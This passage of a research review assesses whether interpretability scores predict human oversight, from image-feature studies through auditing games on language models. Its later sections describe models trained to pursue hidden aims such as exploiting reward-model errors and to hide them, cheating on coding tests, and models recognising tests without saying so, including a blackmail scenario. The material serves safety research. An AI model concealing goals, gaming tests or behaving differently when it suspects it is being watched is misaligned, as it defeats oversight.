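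Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without this shortcut and collected 13,400 responses from 377 people about SAE features from six image models. Participants saw the images that most activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where it is active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image, and others described the feature in words. A program rated how well each description fitted the feature's images and how closely different people's descriptions agreed.

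Locality, the degree to which a feature's activity is concentrated in small regions of an image, best predicted these results. A program can calculate it from the heatmaps. Across the six models, its rank correlation was 0.91 with the accuracy of people's clicks, 0.99 with the fit of their descriptions and 0.82 with the agreement between descriptions. The models' performance at tasks such as classifying images did not correlate significantly with any of these three measures.

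These correlations are less reliable than they look. With only six models, the 0.82 correlation has a rough 95% interval from about zero to 0.98, and it is one of 27 correlations the paper reports for those models. Colin and colleagues used the heatmaps both to calculate locality and to score the clicks and the fit of the descriptions. Agreement between descriptions, the only result they scored without the heatmaps, has the weakest correlation.

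The 2023 experiment compared single units and found that neither the sparseness of a unit's activity nor how sharply it peaked in one place predicted whether people could interpret the unit. This doesn't contradict the result for the six models, because the measures and tasks differ. But a property that ranks six models well may be a poor guide to any single explanation.

For language models, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared people and machines on intruder detection, where the task is to find the one short passage out of five that does not activate an SAE feature. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 features and were right 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each feature correlated with theirs at 0.84, about as high as the 0.87 between two people on a smaller set. For Llama 3.1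 8B, a much smaller model, the correlation was 0.64.

They also compared their own accuracy with the usual scores for written descriptions of the same 56 features. The correlation was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. All three figures are individual-level associations for the same features and people, so the drop from 0.84 to 0.50 comes from differences in the machine's task. Agreement was highest when the machine did the same task as the people. Checking a model's answers is yet another task, so there is little reason to expect even the 0.84 to carry over to it. The raters also knew far more about SAEs than most reviewers would.

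### Changing the score on purpose

None of these correlations can establish that raising a score helps people. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing how correct an explanation was while keeping its format the same. In the study, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would sort line charts into two classes. A highlight on each chart marked the part the AI had supposedly relied on. The researchers had built the AI, so they knew the true region and could set the highlight's overlap with it to 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Each participant saw only one overlap level, with 20 practice charts that revealed the AI's answer and then 20 test charts that did not.

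People predicted the AI less accurately when the highlights had 70% or 55% overlap than when they had 100%. They did no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlights, only some participants did much better than chance. Some of those who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used.

This is good evidence that correctness matters, because participants were randomly assigned to a level. It also suggests that the benefit of a higher score depends on where the score starts. Raising the overlap from 55% to 70% would have no detectable benefit, while raising it from 70% to 100% would help. The surrogate threshold effect would not capture this difference because it assumes a linear relationship between the score and the outcome. However, the study measured prediction, and participants had no errors to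 catch.

### Earlier experiments with heatmaps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) used a task much closer to oversight. They showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from one of two feature-attribution methods, GradCAM or Extremal Perturbation. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday objects and animals, or from Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 breeds.

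For GradCAM on ImageNet, people's accuracy on a photograph correlated at 0.22 with the heatmap's IoU, 0.21 with its Pointing Game result and 0.15 with a pass-or-fail version of IoU. For GradCAM on the dog photographs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both collections, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. These correlations are individual-level because they compare photographs.

The correlations are weaker evidence against the scores than they seem. Nguyen and colleagues calculated them only for photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, because the outlined objects belong to the correct labels. The only mistake a person can make on such a photograph is to reject a right answer, so the correlations don't show whether the scores predict how often people catch wrong answers. Each combination of photograph and explanation also had only about two viewers on average. The highest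 correlation Zimmermann and colleagues could get with thirty answers per unit was 0.82, and the maximum with two would be much lower, so even an excellent score would have shown a weak correlation.

The average results are more damaging. Here the photographs included ones that the classifier got wrong and ones altered to fool it.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
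|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

A separate program produced the heatmap of the most prominent object without using the classifier. This heatmap was about as useful as GradCAM. It would probably also score well on IoU and the Pointing Game, which give higher scores to heatmaps that cover the object.

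Similar training photographs were the most useful addition on ImageNet, but they lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on the dog collection. Most people can tell two everyday objects apart, but few participants knew enough to tell one mountain dog from another. A score that doesn't account for what the reviewer knows can't predict this difference between the collections.

Biessmann and Refiano (2021) compared three attribution methods in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*. They masked photographs of faces so that only the pixels a method ranked highest, from 5% to 60% of the image, were visible. Sixty-two crowdworkers said whether the faces were angry or happy, or that they didn't know. The automated score, which is similar to an insertion score, measured how well the classifier recognised the emotion in the same masked images.

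People consistently did best with guided backpropagation, less well with layer-wise relevance propagation and worst with plain gradients. The automated score showed no significant difference between the methods at most mask sizes, and sometimes ranked plain gradients first. The classifier may partly explain this mismatch, since it was right on only 59% of the unmasked faces. The study compares methods, as a trial-level association requires, but it covers only three, and two random rankings of three methods would match one time in six.

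An earlier and longer account of the experiment, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), reports that when the classifier was wrong, people who saw the guided backpropagation images tended to give the same wrong answer more often than the others did. The method that helped people most therefore also seemed to pass on more of the model's errors. However, participants never saw the classifier's answer, and those who saw plain gradients more often chose "I don't know", which can't match a wrong answer. Some of the difference may reflect how often people gave an answer at all.

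*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested six attribution methods in a larger experiment with 1,150 participants. People studied heatmaps and then tried to predict an image classifier's output in three scenarios. A deletion-based faithfulness score did not predict which methods helped them, and the relationship may even have been slightly negative. No method helped in the scenario built from ImageNet photographs that the classifier got wrong. This is a trial-level comparison, but the outcome is again how well people predict the classifier's output.

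Baer and colleagues suggest that the more accurate heatmaps may also have been more complex, which could explain the negative relationship. They point out that attribution methods differ in appearance and sparsity as well as correctness, so comparing methods can't isolate the effect of correctness. The methods' scores were also often close together, and the differences might have been too small to affect people.

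### Fraud analysts and eight versions of one explanation

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, avoided much of this problem by comparing eight versions of the same kind of explanation in the same display. Their study is also the closest of these to real work. The 37 participants included five professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. They completed 3,735 reviews of cases from five datasets covering card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and health risks in pregnancy.

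The explanations were Shapley values, a feature attribution method from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average amount by which adding it changes the model's score, over every possible order of adding the inputs. Suppose a model gives a payment a fraud score of 10% without the amount or the country, 40% with only the amount, 20% with only the country, and 80% with both. The amount adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 45 points. The country's is 25 points, and together they account for the full rise of 70 points.

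A model can't run with an input missing, however, so a program has to fill the gap. Suppose a different way of filling in the amount raises the score for the country alone from 20% to 50%. The amount's Shapley value then drops to 30 points and the country's rises to 40, so the country now appears to be the main reason for the alarm. The eight versions differ in what they fill in.

For each case, participants saw the model's risk score, the case details and, except in the control condition, an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the four inputs with the largest Shapley values and a few short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Participants then decided whether the case was a risk, and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The same people worked with different versions, and the statistical analysis accounted for case difficulty and participants' experience.

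The results for people are odds ratios. For accuracy and confidence, a value above 1 means an improvement over no explanation. For clarity, it means the version was clearer than average. If reviewers are right on 80% of cases without explanations, their odds of being right are 4 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.19 would raise their accuracy to about 83%.

| What replaces a missing input | Insertion score | Accuracy | Clarity | Confidence |
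|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.88 | 1.04 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The average value | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| A random value from the possible range | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values taken together from another case | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Values taken separately from other cases | 0.75 | 1.19 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.77 | 0.99 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values that would change the model's answer | 0.77 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
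| Values from cases with a chosen range of scores | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

None of the eight versions reliably changed accuracy or sped up the slowest reviews. Several raised confidence, most clearly those that filled in average values, values from similar cases, or values that would change the model's answer (odds ratios between 1.49 and 1.58).

The versions with the best explanation scores were not the ones people found clearest. Filling in values from cases with a chosen range of scores gave the best insertion score and the sparsest explanations, but participants found them confusing. Filling in zeros gave the best deletion score and the least clear explanations. The clearest version tied for the lowest insertion score. Across the eight versions, the averages in the table give a correlation of about −0.7 between the insertion score and clarity (on a log scale).

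### Confidence without accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. An explanation that makes reviewers more confident but no more accurate could lead them to pass cases they would otherwise have rechecked or sent to a colleague. The added confidence would also make the explanation popular, so a team that asked its analysts which version they preferred might choose one of the three that raised confidence most.

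The study doesn't show that this happened. Participants couldn't send a case to anyone else, and the reported accuracy combines cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. If explanations had made people follow the model more, their accuracy would have risen on the cases it got right and fallen on the others. The two effects could have cancelled out, and we can't tell from the published averages whether they did. People did much worse when the model's score was far from the truth, though such cases may also have been harder to judge without a model.

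Confidence was also a poor guide to performance in the work on image models. Colin and colleagues compared six models, and people were most confident in their descriptions of features from DINOv2. Yet DINOv2 ranked last for the accuracy of people's clicks and the agreement between their descriptions, and second to last for how well the descriptions fitted. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, participants' ratings of their own experience tracked their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If that holds more widely, people's ratings are least reliable when the explanations are wrong.

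### Why the fraud study doesn't settle the question

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that standard scores fail to predict how people perceive or use explanations. They tested whether each explanation's scores predicted, case by case, people's ratings of its clarity and of their own confidence. No score was positively associated with either rating, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The study did not test whether the scores predict accuracy, which matters most for oversight.

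The eight averages are too few to fill this gap. Across them, the correlation between the insertion score and the effect on accuracy is about −0.2, again on a log scale, but the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.6. The link could be strongly negative, fairly strongly positive or absent.

The more basic problem is that the versions barely differ in their effect on accuracy. On the log scale, the eight accuracy effects have a standard deviation of about 0.16, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.19. Chance alone could produce that much spread, so the true effects may all be the same. If they are, even a perfect surrogate would appear to fail, because there would be no differences for it to predict.

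Part of the reason is that the eight versions are similar, which also makes the comparison clean. Participants also saw only the four largest Shapley values, although the fraud cases had 54 inputs. The deletion and insertion scores depend on the ranking of all the inputs, so two versions could get different scores and still look identical on the screen.

The study also does not establish that the explanations had no effect. The odds ratio for the most accurate version is 1.19, with a 95% interval from about 0.8 to 1.7. If reviewers were right on 80% of cases without explanations, they might be right on anywhere from 76% to 87% with them, a difference that would matter a great deal to a bank.

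The data are public, so anyone can check whether the scores predict accuracy case by case. That would be worth doing, but it would only measure an individual-level association, which confounding can produce when easy cases get both better explanations and better decisions.

Combining several scores may not help much either. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) compared automated scores with users' ratings of explanations that describe how an input would have to change for the model to give a different answer. The correlations were weak and varied across datasets. Models that predicted users' ratings from several scores explained only a limited share of the variation, and often did worse as more scores were added.

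### What a handful of methods can show

| Study | Participants | Task | Score | Association with people's results | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | About 30 per unit, then 236 | Match images to a unit | Machine Interpretability Score | 0.80 across units, 0.98 across models | Individual; also between models |
| Paulo and Belrose | The two researchers | Find the passage that doesn't belong | Intruder detection, fuzzing, detection | 0.84, 0.69, 0.50 | Individual |
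| Colin and colleagues | 377 | Locate or describe a feature | Locality | 0.82 to 0.99 | Between six models |
| Baer and colleagues | 200 | Predict a simulated AI | Overlap with the true region | Worse at 70% and 55% than at 100% | One experiment that varied the score |
| *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* | 1,150 | Predict a classifier | Deletion | None, or slightly negative | Trial, with six methods |
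| Nguyen and colleagues | 320 | Accept or reject a label | IoU, its pass-or-fail version, Pointing Game | 0.15 to 0.22 in one setting, −0.12 to 0.07 in three | Individual, right labels only |
| Biessmann and Refiano | 62 | Recognise an emotion in a masked face | Classifier's success on the same image | Rankings differ | Trial, with three methods |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | 37 | Decide whether a case is a risk | Deletion, insertion, sparsity and others | No positive link with clarity or confidence; accuracy not tested | Individual |

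None of these studies estimated the trial-level association between an explanation score and an oversight outcome that a team would need before replacing reviewers with a score. The studies that compared explanation methods measured outcomes other than the errors people caught. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to judge whether a model was right, but compared the scores only with people's accuracy in cases where the model was right.

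The table also exaggerates the contrast between simplified and applied tasks. Zimmermann and colleagues had many answers for every unit, and their units ranged from obvious to baffling. Nguyen and colleagues had about two answers for each photograph and explanation, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had eight very similar versions. A narrow range of versions and the noise from having few answers both pull correlations towards zero, so some of the decline would have appeared even if the scores were equally good in both settings. Paulo and Belrose avoided this problem by using the same features and raters throughout, and their correlation still fell as the tasks became less alike.

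A study that compares only a few methods can still disprove a claim about a score. The fraud study, for example, is a counterexample to the belief that better insertion scores make explanations clearer. A study with few conditions can also establish a cause if the conditions differ in only one respect and it assigns participants to them at random, as in the experiment by Baer and colleagues. Any study with a proper control group can estimate whether a particular explanation helps, whatever its score.

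Comparing a handful of methods can't show that a score is reliable. If the true correlation between methods' scores and their effects on reviewers were 0.5, a study of eight methods would have less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it, even if it measured every effect without error. An 80% chance would require about 29 methods. The largest comparison of explanation methods here has eight, and the others have six or fewer.

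The methods in a single study also share participants, a task and a display, so the fraud study is more like one drug trial with eight treatment groups than eight separate trials. Even a strong association within it might not hold for other reviewers, just as similar training photographs helped people with everyday objects but not with dogs.

Medical researchers make up for a shortage of trials by pooling them, which works when the trials all measure the same surrogate and the same outcome. The studies of explanations share almost no scores or outcomes that could be pooled. Two of them measured deletion, but participants in one predicted an image classifier's answers, while participants in the other decided whether a case was a risk.

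## Audits of language models with interpretability tools

Searching a whole model for hidden flaws is harder than accepting or rejecting single answers. Nobody knows all the flaws of a real model, so nobody can grade an auditor's report on it. Researchers therefore use auditing games, in which they train a model to have a particular flaw and auditors who know nothing about the training try to find it. Such a model is called a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

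If the auditors are people, their success in the game is an oversight outcome. In most recent games, however, the auditors are AI agents, which are language models that plan an investigation and run tools over many steps. Their success rate is another surrogate for human oversight outcomes, much closer than a fuzzing score, but how well agents represent human auditors is an open question.

### Four teams of people

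The best-known game with human auditors used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, gave it the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the AI systems that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not only 47 habits. They also trained it not to reveal this aim when questioned.

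A team succeeded if it traced the model's odd behaviour to the supposed errors and listed more than 90% of them. The table shows how many hours teams took to reach the decisive step, which was discovering that the model had learned about these errors.

| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model's parameters, training data, SAEs | Success | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model's parameters, training data, SAEs | Success | 31 |
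| 3 | Model's parameters, training data, no SAEs | Success | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Failure | Over 70 |

The fastest auditor gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features active on it. One feature responded to text about reward models' errors, and the examples that activated it most led the auditor directly to the invented documents. The team without SAEs wrote the opening of the model's answers, phrased as the model's private notes on what not to mention. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models. The team was about to search the training data for that phrase when it found the documents by chance, through a fictional name that appeared in two places.

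These results can't isolate the effect of SAEs. Team 1 was much faster than the team that succeeded without them, but Team 2 was much slower. The teams also differed in size and background. Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and lacked SAEs, the training data and the model's parameters, so any of these differences could explain its failure.

The figure of 1.5 hours is also misleading because Marks and colleagues formed the fastest team after seeing its result. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team. A member in New York found the documents within 90 minutes, before most of the others had woken up in California, and the researchers then split the team so that the rest could keep playing.

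Marks and colleagues later found that the SAE may not have been necessary. They searched the training documents for text similar in meaning to the auditor's sentence, without using the model under audit, and one of the invented documents ranked 20th. SAEs did better when the starting point was an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with chocolate in it. A search for similar text usually failed to find the documents, while the features active on the recipe included one for reward models' errors. But the researchers already knew what to look for when they made this comparison. They concluded that interpretability can help auditors in principle, but that they would need more blind games to be confident that it helps in practice.

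It is hard to run more games with human auditors, because an auditor who has learned the answer can't play again. Estimating the effect of one tool would require many teams, randomly assigned to work with or without it.

### AuditBench and its AI auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI agent, which can start each audit with no memory of the last one, to compare tools on 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Sheshadri and colleagues taught every behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through invented documents that describe it. They combined each way with two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, one more effective than the other, which gave four versions per behaviour.

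The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had an extra tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate language model call counted the audit as a success if any guess was correct. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration, for a total of 896 audits per configuration.

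This measure does not penalise false alarms. Nine wrong guesses do not lower the score if the tenth is right, and every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so an agent could flag every model without raising a false alarm. The success rates are therefore closer to catch rates than to a full oversight outcome.

| Added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
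| User sampling, with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools, text completion, user sampling and prefilling, use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of replying in a chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's side of the conversation. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. Honesty steering, by contrast, pushes the model's internal activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

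Five of the tools read or changed activations, including an SAE and an activation oracle. Whether they helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the audited model. On models trained on documents and given the weaker secrecy training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training. On models given the stronger secrecy training, they lowered the success rate by between 3 and 4 percentage points.

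Some gains were much larger than the averages. For example, one behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the model that had learned this behaviour from documents and had the weaker secrecy training, the agent found it in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with the SAE and 14 with the activation oracle. The SAE features included some related to AI governance, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. But prefilling with automatically generated prompts succeeded in 15 audits without any access to activations.

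### Where the evidence gets lost

A full set of audits was too expensive to repeat for every change to a tool, so Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools with two quicker scores. For the first, Haiku 4.5 receives a tool's outputs in a single prompt and makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the score is whether any guess is right. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is told the hidden behaviour and judges whether each output is strong evidence of it. The tool passes on a model if at least 10% of the tool's outputs are judged to be strong evidence.

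These scores are surrogates, and they were an unreliable guide to choosing a tool. Tools that surfaced accurate evidence in isolation often didn't raise the agent's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and their audit records show several points at which the evidence was lost.

In two-thirds of the audits where the agent had text completion, it never used the tool. Text completion reliably revealed some behaviours when its prompts were generated automatically, but the agent found them in only about 15% of audits when it had to operate the tool itself. It also used prefilling badly, often supplying opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway. An effective tool can therefore fail in an audit because the agent doesn't use it properly. Automatic prompts solved much of this problem, although they also gave the agent many more samples from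 the model, up to 100 at a time.

Other tools drew the agent's attention away from better methods. The agent found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone, but in only 37 with the Petri summaries. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of these agents used their questions to pursue unrelated ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The summaries did help with one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, which the agent found in 41 audits instead of 17. A score that rates only the summaries could reflect that gain but not the loss on animal welfare. The loss is a side effect, like reviewers becoming less careful in the worked example of the surrogate paradox.

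Honesty steering comes closest to the paradox. Sheshadri and colleagues chose the steering strength based on how often the steered answers gave strong evidence of the hidden behaviour, while keeping the answers coherent. But steered models also confessed to faults they didn't have. The agent followed up these false confessions, and its success rate fell by 13 points.

In other audits, the agent had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE output included a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. The Petri summaries described this behavior, but the agent reported it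 as flattery.

The strong-evidence score can't detect this kind of failure, because its judge already knows the answer. Someone who knows that the model cheats on tests will see at once why a feature about programming formats matters, but an auditor first has to consider that the model might be cheating.

The gap may be somewhat smaller than it appears, because the quick scores and the audits didn't use the same material. The scores for the SAE and the activation oracle came from one prompt, "What is your goal?", whereas the agent received readings from 50 prompts and had to sort through them. For prefilling, the researchers wrote the prompts themselves. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect that more capable agents may use tools better, and Haiku 4.5 is weaker than the agents in some later studies. But human reviewers can also ignore a tool, follow a false lead or miss the point of a correct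 reading, and a score based only on the tool's output would not detect these errors.

AuditBench comes closer than the studies of heatmaps and fraud cases to providing the data needed to estimate a trial-level association. Ten methods, including plain prompting, have both a quick score and a success rate on the same models. Ten is still too few to detect a moderate correlation reliably, and the success rates are for an AI agent rather than a human overseer.

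### A success for natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that pleases reward models, this time with an AI auditor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. The auditor won if its report established that the audited model knew its odd behaviours exploited documented errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time with a natural-language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

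In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and then used the autoencoder to read the model's activations as text. The text described the chocolate as an instance of a known reward-model bias. The autoencoder's training text contained none of the invented documents, so it wasn't just retrieving them. But it began as a copy of the audited model and could draw on what that model had learned.

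This is the clearest positive result for an activation-reading tool in an audit, and it comes from the condition in which the human team had failed. But more than five in six audits still failed, and all the audits concerned one model with one flaw. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from the layer where earlier research had already located a feature for reward models' errors. An autoencoder at a later layer didn't produce the relevant terms, and an auditor facing an unknown flaw wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which the earlier rules had undervalued. The change seems fair, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of earlier games.

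The benefit also depended on how much of the training data the agent could search. When it could search all the data, the autoencoder still raised its success rate. When it could search only the part that contained the invented documents, it often searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once. The autoencoder then gave no benefit and was almost a distraction. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any condition.

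### Pando and the value of what the auditor already has

An interpretability tool can appear to help when it only repeats what the auditor could have learned by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tests whether tools help beyond that. It uses 720 small language models trained to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depends on one to four of them. One rule might flag a request when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. A third of the models explain their decisions correctly, a third give no explanation, and a third confidently cite facts that play no part in the rule.

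The auditors were again language models. GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the audited model's decisions, sometimes with a tool's output for the same inputs, and wrote a hypothesis about the rule behind the decisions. GPT-4.1 then used this hypothesis to predict the audited model's decisions on 90 other inputs.

| Extra information | Models that explain correctly | Models without explanations | Models that explain misleadingly |
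|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| SAE features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |

The model's own explanation helped most when it was correct. It made little difference with models that hadn't learned to explain themselves, and it lowered accuracy by about 2 points when it was misleading. Relevance patching, a form of feature attribution, helped in all three groups. SAEs and two other tools that read the model's internals gave no reliable benefit. On models without explanations, a simple program reached 77.1% by sampling possible rules and taking a vote among those that fitted the ten examples. So the auditors could have gained about 2 points from better reasoning alone.

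Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let D be the ten examples, V the model's own explanation, X a new input, Y the model's decision on it and W the tool's output. If Acc is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the information in brackets, then

Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √[½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X)].

I(Y; W | D, V, X) is the information that the tool's output adds about the decision once the auditor has everything else. If it is 0.02 nats, the tool can raise accuracy by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If it is zero, the tool can't help, even if its output is accurate. Scores such as fuzzing and detection don't subtract what the auditor already has, so a tool could score perfectly and provide no uplift.

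Relevance patching improved accuracy less than it improved the identification of relevant facts. Zhong and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.1 identified these facts using an F1 score like the one for the SAE experts' labels. On models without explanations, relevance patching raised F1 by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. With rules that used four facts, the gains were 22.7 and 3.6 points. An auditor who knows the right facts must still work out how they combine, and a rule with four facts has 15 branching points. A team that used F1 as a surrogate would have expected a much larger improvement in accuracy.

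The tools that failed mostly picked up the wrong information. Zhong and colleagues tested what explained the differences in how much importance each tool gave to five of the facts in one scenario. With relevance patching, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation. The logit lens turns activations partway through a model directly into predicted words. With this tool, whether a fact belonged to the rule explained only about 2% of the variation, and which fact it was explained 47%. The logit lens was responding to the subject of the input, which the auditor could already see.

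*Pando* argues that tools that struggle in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is plausible for the general problem of separating what a model uses from what it only represents, but less convincing for tools meant to detect broad concepts such as deception, because the models in *Pando* do little except apply a small rule.

### CHIVE and behaviour that nobody planted

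A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted. Their automated procedure, CHIVE, samples 30 answers to each prompt. An AI investigator picks out behaviour that seems unexpected, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

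In one example, Google's Gemma model made a coding mistake. The investigator suspected that the names of two parameters had misled the model. If so, renaming them should prevent the mistake. Researchers can measure whether an edit like this changes the behaviour, and it may not. Unlike AuditBench, the test therefore penalizes a predictor that treats every suspected cause as real.

The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the transcript, the behaviour and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also make five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but none of them led to better predictions than the transcript alone.

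The full paper, *Would This Change Your Answer?*, describes attempts to overturn this result. The outcome was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors, and there was still no uplift after Claude Fable 5 spent a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool.

The predictor did use the tools' readings. For the coding mistake, it read in the autoencoder's text that the model was probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped it identify the parameter names as the cause. Other readings lacked the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled the gains. The readings usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript normally showed both already. The predictor had to determine whether the feature caused the behaviour, and the readings almost never described a causal link.

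| Study | Auditors | Test | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | People, in four teams | Find a hidden aim | One of two teams succeeded | Both teams with SAEs succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | Find a hidden behaviour, easiest models | 40.2% | 46.9%, average of five activation tools |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | AI agent | Find the same hidden aim without training data | Under 3% | 12% to 15% with a natural-language autoencoder |
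| Zhong and colleagues | Two language models | Predict decisions without explanations | 75.0% | 79.7% with relevance patching, 74.9% with SAEs |
| Karvonen and colleagues | AI agents | Predict the effect of editing a prompt | Transcript alone | No uplift from three activation-reading tools |

Only the top row has human auditors, and its comparison is the weakest. The other four rows have proper controls, but they measure how much a tool helps a language model do the auditing.

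### When behaviour can't settle the question

Karvonen and colleagues argue that interpretability tools may still be useful despite their null result, because the test favours behavioural methods. They could only include questions that they could answer by rerunning the model, and anyone who can do that doesn't need interpretability. Anthropic's auditors mostly use the tools on questions that can't be answered this way, such as whether a model believed it had permission for what it did. The behaviours in CHIVE are also fairly simple, and more sophisticated ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, may leave a clearer trace in the activations.

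This argument has some support from the auditor experiment with natural-language autoencoders, where conversation rarely revealed the hidden aim and the tool helped. But it would also excuse almost any failure, because it places the tools' value where nobody can check it. Karvonen and colleagues find the lack of uplift on simple questions discouraging for harder ones, and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They also point out that claims about belief often imply something testable. For example, a report that a model thought it had permission is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it not thought so.

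A model's behaviour may not reveal whether it recognises a test. A model that recognises one may behave better than it would in real use, and it doesn't always mention its suspicion. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder showed signs of such recognition in 16% of transcripts, although Claude never mentioned it. A transcript counted if the autoencoder's reading at any of 50 randomly chosen tokens contained such signs. In ordinary use by people who had agreed to share their data, the figure was under 1%.

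Nobody can check whether these percentages are correct, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether they moved in the expected direction. More realistic prompts tended to lower them, and pushing the model's activations towards a representation of being tested raised them. These results support using the readings to compare tests, but they don't show that the percentages themselves are accurate. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the readings indicated recognition of the test less often than the model's own words did, partly because the readings covered only 50 tokens of a long answer.

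### Test models affect the results

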